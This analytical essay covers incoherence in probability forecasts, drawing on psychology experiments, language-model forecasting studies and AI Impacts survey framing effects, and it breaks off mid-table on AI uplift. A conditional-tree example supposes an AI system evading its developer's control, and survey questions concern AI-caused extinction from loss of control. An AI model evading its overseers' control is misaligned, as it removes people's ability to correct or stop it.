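Most incoherence in laboratory experiments comes from how people judge likelihood, and experts are prone to it too. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the geometric mean of the estimates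 was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

This is the *conjunction fallacy*. People can commit it even when they see both options side by side. In the best-known version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". People answering a survey about AI are prone to the same mistake whenever it describes a detailed route to disaster.

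People also give higher totals when a question lists the ways an event could happen. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one experiment, Stanford students put the chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Other students gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. By the same logic, forecasters would probably give "an AI system causes a major accident" a lower probability than the sum of separate answers about cyberattacks, power grids, financial markets and everything else.

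Probability estimates also depend on how a question divides the options, which is called *partition dependence*. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full list gave 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so "all other problems" covered those too. Going by the first group's answers, it should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. One possible explanation, from support theory, is that the missing causes did not come to mind. Another is that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options they see and then adjust too little. If a survey question about which developer will be first to cross a threshold offers "A", "B" and "other", people will probably give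 "other" less than they would give in total to "other" and five more companies if those companies were listed separately.

Consistency checks on a single questionnaire will miss much of this incoherence. Each person in the car experiment could have given answers that added up to 100%. The incoherence appeared only when the researchers compared people who had seen different lists. A respondent can therefore pass every check in a survey and still give probabilities that depend heavily on how the designers divided the options.

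### Giving coherent people more weight

If people whose probabilities are coherent know more, giving their forecasts more weight should improve a group forecast. Collins and colleagues tested this by reanalysing two earlier sets of experiments. In one, published by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues in 2013, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for statements on 60 general-knowledge topics, with four linked statements per topic. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Since the two men can't both have been first, the probabilities that each was first should add up to the probability that either was.

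Collins and colleagues first replaced each student's answers with the nearest coherent set, then set the student's weight by how far the answers had moved. One of their formulas is

weight = e^(−β × distance),

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and β controls how severely the formula treats incoherence. Suppose one student gives 90% to Armstrong, 10% to Aldrin and 100% to either. These answers are coherent, so the distance is zero and the weight is 1. Another gives 60%, 50% and 80%. The repair changes these to 50%, 40% and 90%, a distance of about 0.17. The group's forecast for Armstrong then depends on β:

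| β | Weight of the incoherent student | Group forecast for Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 90% |

The team tried two other weighting formulas. One used the gap in coherence between each person and the least coherent member of the group. The other used rank, and its mildest version gave the most coherent person a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. The team drew random groups of up to 100 from the students, allowing repeats, and compared the weighted forecasts with plain averages.

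In the best case, weighting cut the average error by 21.4%. A group of about ten people was enough to get most of the benefit. Heavier weighting generally reduced the error further, but it also made a weighted forecast slightly more likely to do worse than the plain average. This happened when the weighting favored someone who was coherent and certain but wrong.

The 21.4% probably overstates the benefit. Collins and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, which rewards people for claiming more certainty than they have. Heavy weights tended to favour people who answered 0% or 100%, so some of the gain may come from the scoring method. Karvetski's team had scored the same students with the Brier score and also found that weighting helped, which suggests that the effect is real even if its size is uncertain.

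Weighting worked much less well when the team measured each student's coherence on the other 59 topics, with gains that were small and erratic at best. A student who was coherent about the moon landing probably knew who landed first, but that coherence was little help in predicting whether the student knew the answers on other topics. Coherence seems to have indicated knowledge of a particular fact more than good judgement in general.

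In the other dataset, from Charley Wu and colleagues, 2,858 people answered questions about a fictional island with two species of turtle that looked identical but differed in how often they carried certain genes. Some participants learned how common each species was and how often each carried a gene, then worked out how common the gene was overall and how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to a given species. Others did the reverse. Weighting by coherence cut the error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one set of questions also helped predict accuracy on another.

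This larger gain is less relevant to forecasts, because participants had all the numbers they needed to calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem. Anyone who applied the theorem correctly was both coherent and accurate. Nobody can calculate the date of an AI breakthrough this way. The result is more relevant to conditional questions, where a respondent has already given the probabilities that determine the answer.

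The turtle data also show how weighting can fail. Four participants answered 50% to every question, which made their answers coherent by accident, but their average error was about 25 percentage points. In one version of the task, with the heaviest weights, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these participants, who then received a large share of the weight.

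### Asking linked questions together or apart

Karvetski's team showed some students all four statements about a topic in a row. The others judged one statement from each of the 60 topics before returning to any topic. Weighting worked better when the related statements were spread out. Even in groups of two, it then beat the plain average in more than 82% of random draws, compared with a minimum of 59% when the statements came together.

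The likely reason is that someone who sees the linked questions together can make the answers add up without knowing anything about the subject. A student who doesn't know who was first on the moon could give Armstrong 60% and Aldrin 30%, then write 90% for "one or the other". If dozens of other statements separate these questions, the student will find it hard to remember the earlier numbers. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first doesn't need to remember them, because that knowledge leads to the same coherent probabilities each time.

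People who notice that a survey is checking for consistency can raise their coherence scores without adding any information. They can write down their earlier answers and calculate the rest, or choose answers that are easy to reconcile, such as 50% for both an event and its negation. Karvetski's team found that weighting forecasts by coherence worked better when they left out the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must total 100%, since students who answered 50% to both passed it automatically.

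Collins and colleagues therefore recommend making the links between related questions as clear as possible when the answer depends on combining probabilities correctly, as in the turtle problem. They recommend separating the questions when the aim is to find out who knows the subject. A survey can do both by asking the questions separately first and then showing respondents where their answers conflict, as long as the analyst keeps the original answers.

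### Consistency and accuracy in language models

Language models are easier to study than people because researchers can ask them thousands of linked questions, each in a session with no memory of the others. Paleka and colleagues tested about a dozen combinations of models and prompts, using 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles. Most of these forecasters answered 500 sets of linked questions for each of ten checks. All the original questions had known outcomes, so the team could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The correlations for some of the checks are below. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

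| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage measure | Forecasting sites, frequentist measure | News, arbitrage measure | News, frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Scores on the conditional check predicted accuracy best. On news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. This may be partly because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but fails the conditional one.

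These correlations are uncertain because each is based on so few forecasters. With a dozen forecasters, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.49 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correlations may also arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge, with their Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, both lower than for the ten consistency checks combined. Consistency therefore seems to carry some information about accuracy beyond general ability.

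In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship on a narrower task. They showed 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 linked questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a return somewhere in those two ranges. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked by betting equal amounts on all three.

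The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns, which would have affected their accuracy scores.

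Small changes to the questions had large effects on consistency. Adding questions that linked two stocks made the forecasts less consistent, as did naming the company. Adding a recent headline about the company made them much less consistent. The main test model's answers also became far less consistent when the prompt told it to count how often past returns had fallen in each range, start from those proportions and then apply judgement. Just giving the model the counts made its answers more consistent. Extra information can therefore make a forecaster less consistent, perhaps because it affects the answer to each question differently. The same might happen to an engineer who has seen unpublished test results, although nobody has tested this.

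*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, uses a looser idea of consistency. It looks for forecasts that are logically compatible but hard to believe together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia did invade another European country, the target would almost certainly be Austria. A language model reviews each agent's forecasts for problems like this and revises them. FutureSearch measures inconsistency as the average size of these revisions, in percentage points per question.

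FutureSearch applied this measure to nine agents that had each answered 1,430 questions with known outcomes. The most consistent agent, which needed revisions of 0.96 points per question, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, which needed 2.04 points, was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences between agents were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs on the consistency measure, compared with 22 on Brier scores.

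These are the company's own results, and the measure captures more than consistency. The reviewing model has to judge which combinations of forecasts are plausible, so the number of points it moves partly reflects how much its judgments differ from the agent's. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents with similar judgments will look both consistent and accurate. An expert with unusual but correct views about AI could get a poor score for the same reason.

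### Does removing the inconsistency help?

Even if consistency and accuracy are correlated, making forecasts more consistent won't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this didn't reliably improve their accuracy. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks.

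Training for accuracy, however, can improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions based on news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions, which run up to 2028, the model's consistency improved by 44% on the arbitrage measures and 19% on the frequentist ones. These are overall figures, so consistency could have improved much more on some kinds of link than on others, or worsened on some. They also can't show whether the model's forecasts for 2028 became more accurate.

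The most informative experiment on repairing inconsistent forecasts is in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026). They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and generated related questions for each of 1,587 test questions. The original forecasts were often badly inconsistent. For sets of exclusive outcomes whose probabilities should have totalled 100%, the root-mean-square error was about 47 percentage points. How often agents fail simple logical checks evidently depends on the agent and the questions. FutureSearch claims that the best agents rarely fail them.

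Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts. For each group of linked questions, it saw the probabilities and the reasoning that GPT-5.1 had given for them. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large changes. They compared it with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one of its parts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must total 100%" |
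|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method, without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method, with ten answers to one question in place of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Full method, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Least-squares repair | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the probabilities consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

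The full method improved accuracy by 9.3%, as measured by the Brier score (lower is better). Yuan and colleagues present it as a way to improve consistency and accuracy together, and it does, but the accuracy gain doesn't seem to come from the consistency. Accuracy improved about as much without any reward for consistency, and almost as much when the model was given no linked questions. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain but left the forecasts nearly as consistent. Similarly, GPT-5.1 made its forecasts worse when given only the probabilities and the rules, but improved them by 5.8% when also given the reasoning, even though the results remained inconsistent.

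FutureSearch reports that its revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, with statistically significant improvements for four. The largest improvement was 0.0031, and the least consistent agents generally gained the most. Here too, the reviewing model used judgements of plausibility as well as logic. Least-squares repair, which uses logic alone, gave only a modest improvement in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. An analyst who wants more accurate forecasts should therefore find out why the answers conflict, because forcing them to agree improves accuracy much less.

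### What applies to a few dozen experts

A developer that surveys its staff might get 20 people to answer ten linked questions each, which is far too few questions to rank them by coherence. FutureSearch needed 1,430 questions per agent to separate most of its nine agents, and those agents, unlike people, don't get tired or round to the nearest 10%. The language models in the other studies also varied widely in ability, whereas engineers on the same team have similar training and see much of the same evidence. Differences in the engineers' coherence may therefore mostly reflect how carefully they filled in the form.

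The general-knowledge experiments have a different limitation, which is that their questions had known answers. Some students knew who first walked on the moon, and their certainty made their answers coherent. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to run a research laboratory, so a well-informed respondent should usually be uncertain and will have to work to keep their answers consistent. A sceptic who gives every dramatic development a 1% chance by every date will pass most checks with less effort, as will an enthusiast who gives 99%.

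These problems make it risky to weight staff forecasts by coherence. With 20 respondents, even the mildest rank-based formula gives the three most coherent people 51% of the weight. Those three might be the best informed, the most dogmatic, or the only ones who checked their arithmetic. The engineer who had heard that managers were planning a delay would lose influence because her best-informed answer conflicted with her other answers. Equal weights are a safer default for long-range questions unless there is separate evidence about who forecasts well, such as scores on past forecasts.

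Questions about existing models are more like questions about the moon landing. If a developer asks whether a model can already complete a certain cyberattack, some of the staff may have watched it succeed or fail. Those who did should give consistent answers to separated questions because they know the result. Coherence is therefore a more useful clue to accuracy here, although asking who has seen the test is simpler and more reliable.

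Large conflicts between a respondent's answers are worth following up in any survey, since they can come from private information as well as from mistakes. The language-model experiments suggest that the respondent's explanation will often be more useful than the corrected probability. A short survey can collect explanations by asking for a sentence of reasoning with each important probability, before respondents learn which of their answers conflict. Conditional questions are the best to include, since they had the strongest link with accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' tests.

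## Surveys that ask AI researchers the same thing in different ways

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys collect forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and also test how wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Random subsets of respondents often received different versions of a question, a design known as a *split-sample test*. Because the groups are random, they should hold similar beliefs on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the questions.

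A split sample, in which random groups each answer a different question, can reveal incoherence that no one person's answers would show, as in the experiment on why cars fail to start. If logic requires event Y to be at least as likely as event X by any given date, two large random groups of coherent people should give average probabilities in that order, apart from sampling error. If the order is clearly reversed, some respondents, whom the test can't identify, either would have contradicted themselves had they answered both questions or understood the questions differently from the designers.

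### All tasks and all occupations

The surveys define human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labor* arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions come with instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

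If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. High-level machine intelligence therefore implies full automation of labor. The reverse doesn't hold, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. So full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high.

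Researchers instead forecast that machines will be able to do all tasks decades before they can do all occupations. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a gap in the 2016 survey, which forecast that full automation of occupations was 122 years away.

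The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations persisted in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

| Survey | All tasks, 50% by | Years away | All occupations, 50% by | Years away | Ratio |
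|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 4.1 |

The gap narrowed from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024, but both dates also moved closer, and the gap grew relative to the time remaining. The mismatch also appears in nearer-term forecasts. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 10% probability in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, which were 4 and 14 years away, a ratio of 3.5.

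Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio, the 2024 team doesn't know either. The 2023 paper lists several differences between the questions besides the definitions, and some of them can be checked against other numbers in the survey.

A difference in wording can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, so people who answered the question about occupations may have allowed for wars or collapses. The forecast for tasks rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it was probably near 30% in 2037, when the forecast for occupations was 10%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance of a disruption that blocks automation by 2037.

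Respondents might also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". But elsewhere in the survey, researchers forecast that in 17 years, well before 2047, AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. Some manual jobs are harder than wiring a house, but that seems unlikely to explain a delay until 2116.

A third possibility is that people ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would replace workers. Some careful readers seem to have made this mistake. In a review of AGI forecasting that cites the survey, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's definition.

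The earlier questions may also matter. Before forecasting full automation, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field. Support theory would predict later dates from people who have just thought of a job that machines will struggle with, because they have a reason for a late date fresh in mind. The other group did not do this exercise.

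Whatever the cause, researchers probably don't mean both dates literally. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* handles the disagreement by pooling the two measures and reporting a range, with full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A range is better than a single year, but this one starts a year after the question about tasks, taken alone, reaches 50%, and a reader who sees only the range would not learn that the two questions disagree.

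### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Every question in the series about when something will happen comes in two forms. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a separate survey from 2019 that also used both, gives typical wordings. The fixed-year version asks, "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" The fixed-probability version asks, "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" (The 2019 survey required only that machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, so its dates aren't comparable with those for "every task".)

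In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person saw the same framing throughout, to limit confusion.

If a person's forecasts are coherent, their answers to both versions describe the same curve of probability rising over time. Suppose someone believes the probability that the event has not yet happened halves every 20 years. Asked how likely the event is within a fixed number of years, they should answer about 29% for 10 years, 50% for 20 and 82% for 50. Asked when the probability will reach a fixed level, they should answer about 3 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%. An analyst could recover the curve from either set of answers.

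Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This isn't the same as averaging people's own 50% years. If one person's curve reaches 50% at 10 years and another's at 100, and both curves are exponential (a constant chance each year until the event happens), the average curve reaches 50% at 26 years, much closer to the earlier forecast.

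The two halves of the sample produced different curves because their questions were worded differently. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-probability group's curve reached 50% in 2040, 17 years from 2023, and the fixed-year group's reached it in 2057, 34 years from 2023. AI Impacts gives the two framings equal weight because it has no evidence on which is more accurate, and this produces the headline figure of 2047. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the earlier surveys.

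The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023, the change that drew attention to the survey's abstract and to later summaries of it. But both surveys used both framings, so the framing effects should roughly cancel when the two years are compared, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Researchers' expectations did move, though the survey is much less informative about the date they moved to.

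One likely contributor is that fixed-probability questions make it awkward to express doubt that something will ever happen. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines never outperform people at everything can answer fixed-year questions with 70% or less for every date, but has no year to give when asked when the probability will reach 90%. The curve-fitting step can't represent this doubt either, because every gamma distribution eventually approaches 100%.

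### Subjective experience in AI systems

This problem is clearer in a survey about AI experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI systems would have experiences such as perception, pleasure and pain. Each respondent saw one of the two framings.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
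| *Fixed year: median probability* | | |
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| *Fixed probability: median year* | | |
| 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

A median year can be translated into a median probability. If a group's median year for 90% is 2100, at least half the group put the probability by 2100 at 90% or more. A similar group that answers the fixed-year version should therefore give a median of at least 90% for 2100. Researchers' median for 2100 was 70%. The public's answers were less consistent. Their median year for 90% was 2075, which also implies a median of at least 90% for 2100, but their median was 60%.

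Different people answered each version, so the mismatch doesn't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. It tests the effect of wording only if researchers were randomly assigned to the versions. Otherwise, the fixed-probability group might have contained more people who expect machines to become conscious. Medians also don't show how many people the wording affected. In principle, 49% of the researchers in the fixed-year group could have given probabilities of at least 90%, and the other 51% could have given 70% or less. A change in a few people's answers would then have closed the gap, and with perhaps 290 researchers per version, chance could easily produce an imbalance of a few percentage points.

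A better reason to distrust the 90% dates is that respondents to the fixed-probability version could not choose "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. When researchers were asked separately for the probability that AI systems will *never* have subjective experience, the median answer was 10% and the average was 29%. Anyone who gives "never" more than 10% must stay below 90% for every year to be consistent. So a large share of the researchers, perhaps close to half, had to name a 90% year even though no year fit their beliefs. The public gave "never" a median of 25%, which is consistent with the larger mismatch in its answers.

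The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the midpoints for the two framings (p = .882). However, the midpoint can stay the same when the two ends of a curve shift in opposite directions. A straight line between the fixed-probability medians for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% for 2034, below the 25% from the fixed-year version, but by 2100 the fixed-probability answers are higher. A developer that cares about small chances in the near future, or about what would count as near-certainty, needs to look at the ends of the curve.

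### Questions about extinction

Some changes of wording have only small effects on the answers. The 2023 survey asked each respondent one of three questions about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Everyone who completed the survey also gave a probability that the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other, and treats the finding as robust.

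No version of the question led the median researcher to dismiss the risk, but the answers to two versions break a rule of probability. The general question asked about extinction caused by "future AI advances". Another asked only about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is one way the first could happen and so can't be more probable. Yet respondents gave the narrower event a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, against 5% and 16.2% for the broader one. Based on the spread and sample sizes in Grace and colleagues, the difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The narrower event also had the higher mean in the 2022 survey, at 20.5% against 15.7%.

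This resembles the conjunction fallacy in the example of the invasion of Poland, since the question that mentions loss of control suggests how the disaster could happen and the vaguer question doesn't. The effect is only a few percentage points. The discrepancy was bigger for the question on "extremely bad" effects, where the mean answer was 9% even though that category includes extinction as well as other disasters. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, good and bad, which may have reminded them how much else could happen. This comparison is also more useful than the others because the same people answered both questions, so AI Impacts could check which of them gave extinction a higher probability than the category that contains it.

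### Conditional trees

Checking individuals is easier when the survey is designed for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, uses *conditional trees* for this. An expert on AI risk first gives the probability of a distant outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and then gives a new probability for it supposing that a nearer event has happened. Repeating this for other events, alone or in sequence, produces a tree with a probability at each branch.

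The branches have to average out to the original number. Let *p* be the original probability of catastrophe, *q* the probability of the nearer event, *p*₁ the probability of catastrophe if that event happens, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. Then

*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She also puts a 20% chance on a serious accident by 2030 in which an AI system evades its developer's control, and says she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 25% if it happened. The accident scenario then contributes 0.2 × 25%, or 5 percentage points, to her 10%. The other 5 points must come from the 80% chance of no such accident, so she should lower her estimate to 6.25% if none happens by then. If she says she would stay at 10%, her answers are incoherent. This mistake is easy to make because people find it more natural to be alarmed by an accident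 than reassured by its absence.

The formula also limits how much a nearer event can raise a forecast. Since *p*₀ can't be negative, *p*₁ can't exceed *p*/*q*. If an expert's forecast is 10% and they give a nearer event a 40% chance, their forecast can rise to at most 25% if that event occurs. Nor can anyone coherently expect their forecast to rise on average. An engineer who says "I'm at 10% now, but I expect to be at 20% after the next round of tests" should already be at 20%.

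The formula works as a check only if the interviewer asks for *p*₀ separately. If the analyst calculates *p*₀ from the expert's other answers, the tree will balance automatically unless those answers exceed the cap.

The same numbers show which nearer events are worth watching. An honest forecaster at 10% expects a Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09. Learning whether the nearer event happened lowers the expected penalty by

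*q*(1 − *q*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The first part is large when the event could easily go either way, and the second when the two results would lead to very different beliefs. Here are three invented events for the same expert:

| Nearer event by 2030 | *q* | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Reduction in expected penalty | As a share of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loss-of-control accident | 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.0056 | 6.3% |
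| AI-caused disaster that kills a million people | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 0.0025 | 2.8% |
| A model passes a well-known research benchmark | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.0004 | 0.4% |

The disaster would change the expert's mind most, but the accident is more than twice as informative because it is much more likely to happen. The benchmark result is hard to predict but would hardly change her opinion. Even learning whether the accident happened would remove little of her uncertainty, which is normal when the outcome comes 70 years after the evidence.

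Once 2030 arrives, the institute can also use the tree to check the expert's earlier answers. If the accident has happened, it can ask her again and see whether her forecast has moved to roughly 25%. A modest difference would mean little, because she will have learned other things in the meantime. If she is still at 10%, her answer about what would change her mind was wrong.

### What the gaps say about researchers' beliefs

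One explanation for the gaps is that many respondents have no settled belief about these events and make up a number when asked for one. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but there are hints of the same problem in the 2023 survey. The forecast date for full automation of labor moved 48 years closer in about a year, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved by one year on average. It is hard to think of a discovery in 2023 that would justify both changes. However, the gaps are in the same direction in repeated surveys with new respondents. If people were picking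 numbers at random, the errors would tend to cancel in samples this large, so the wording must at least push answers in a consistent direction.

Alternatively, respondents may have understood the questions differently. Each answer may then be sensible for the question as the respondent read it, and the answers seem inconsistent only because the analyst assumes the readings match. This explanation is most convincing for the questions about tasks and occupations, where a published review mistook feasibility for deployment. A milder misreading may have come from the missing "never" option, since respondents who couldn't give an honest answer may have taken "90%" to mean something like "almost certain, if it happens at all". The explanation is less convincing for the question about 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence, where both halves of the sample saw the same definition.

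The remaining possibility is that the beliefs are real but imprecise. A researcher might think that human-level AI is 15 to 40 years away and have no grounds for choosing a year within that range. If fixed-probability questions draw an answer from the near end and fixed-year questions draw one from the far end, 17 and 34 years are both fair reports of the same opinion. Imprecision would also explain how expectations under either framing could shift after a year of rapid progress. It is a poor explanation for the gap between tasks and occupations, because a belief vague enough to cover both 24 and 93 years would be of little use as a forecast.

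These explanations are probably all partly true. Imprecision seems the most likely cause of the framing gap in the AI Impacts surveys, and different readings of the questions seem the most likely cause of the gap between tasks and occupations. Split samples can't confirm either explanation, because each respondent answers only one version of the question.

Surveying the same people again would separate the explanations. A few weeks after the first survey, a randomly chosen half would answer exactly the same question again, and the rest would answer the other version. The delay would make it harder for respondents to match their earlier numbers. An interviewer would then show them any conflict between their answers and ask what they had in mind.

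| If the cause is | Same question again | Other version | When shown the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable beliefs | Large changes | Large changes | Changes an answer, but can't give a reason |
| Different readings | Little change | The gap reappears | Keeps both answers and explains how the events differ |
| Imprecise beliefs | Small changes | The gap reappears | Accepts either answer, or gives a range that covers both |

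Surveys lack the first column more often than any other. Without it, an analyst who finds that someone's forecast moved by ten years between two versions of a question can't tell whether it would have moved that much anyway.

Asking the same people again takes a lot of work for AI Impacts, which sent 19,874 invitations to get its 1,580 usable responses in 2024. Its survey also reaches few of the people whose answers matter most in safety decisions, because researchers at leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. A developer with 20 engineers in one building can reach them easily but has too few to compare separate groups reliably. If it splits them into groups of ten, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 20 points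 could easily be due to chance. Asking all 20 engineers twice takes an afternoon or two and gives 20 pairs of answers, each from the same person.

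## Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

Researchers should find it easier to estimate how much today's AI tools help with their daily work than to forecast the arrival of human-level AI, which they have never experienced. Developers want these estimates because AI that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, and some safety frameworks include a capability threshold for such AI. But respondents still have to imagine doing the same month of work without AI, and hardly anyone can check that guess.

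*Uplift* is the factor by which AI tools raise a worker's output. A 2x uplift in speed means that tasks take half as long, while a 2x uplift in value means that the worker produces twice as much of whatever the employer cares about. The two figures differ when people change what they work on.

### Speed and value

In a note from May, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends her day writing documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Each takes an hour, so she finishes four of each in eight hours. An AI tool then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. If she still spends half her day on each, she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Her uplift depends on what one compares:

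| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks (four documents, four pull requests) | 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with it | 1.33x |
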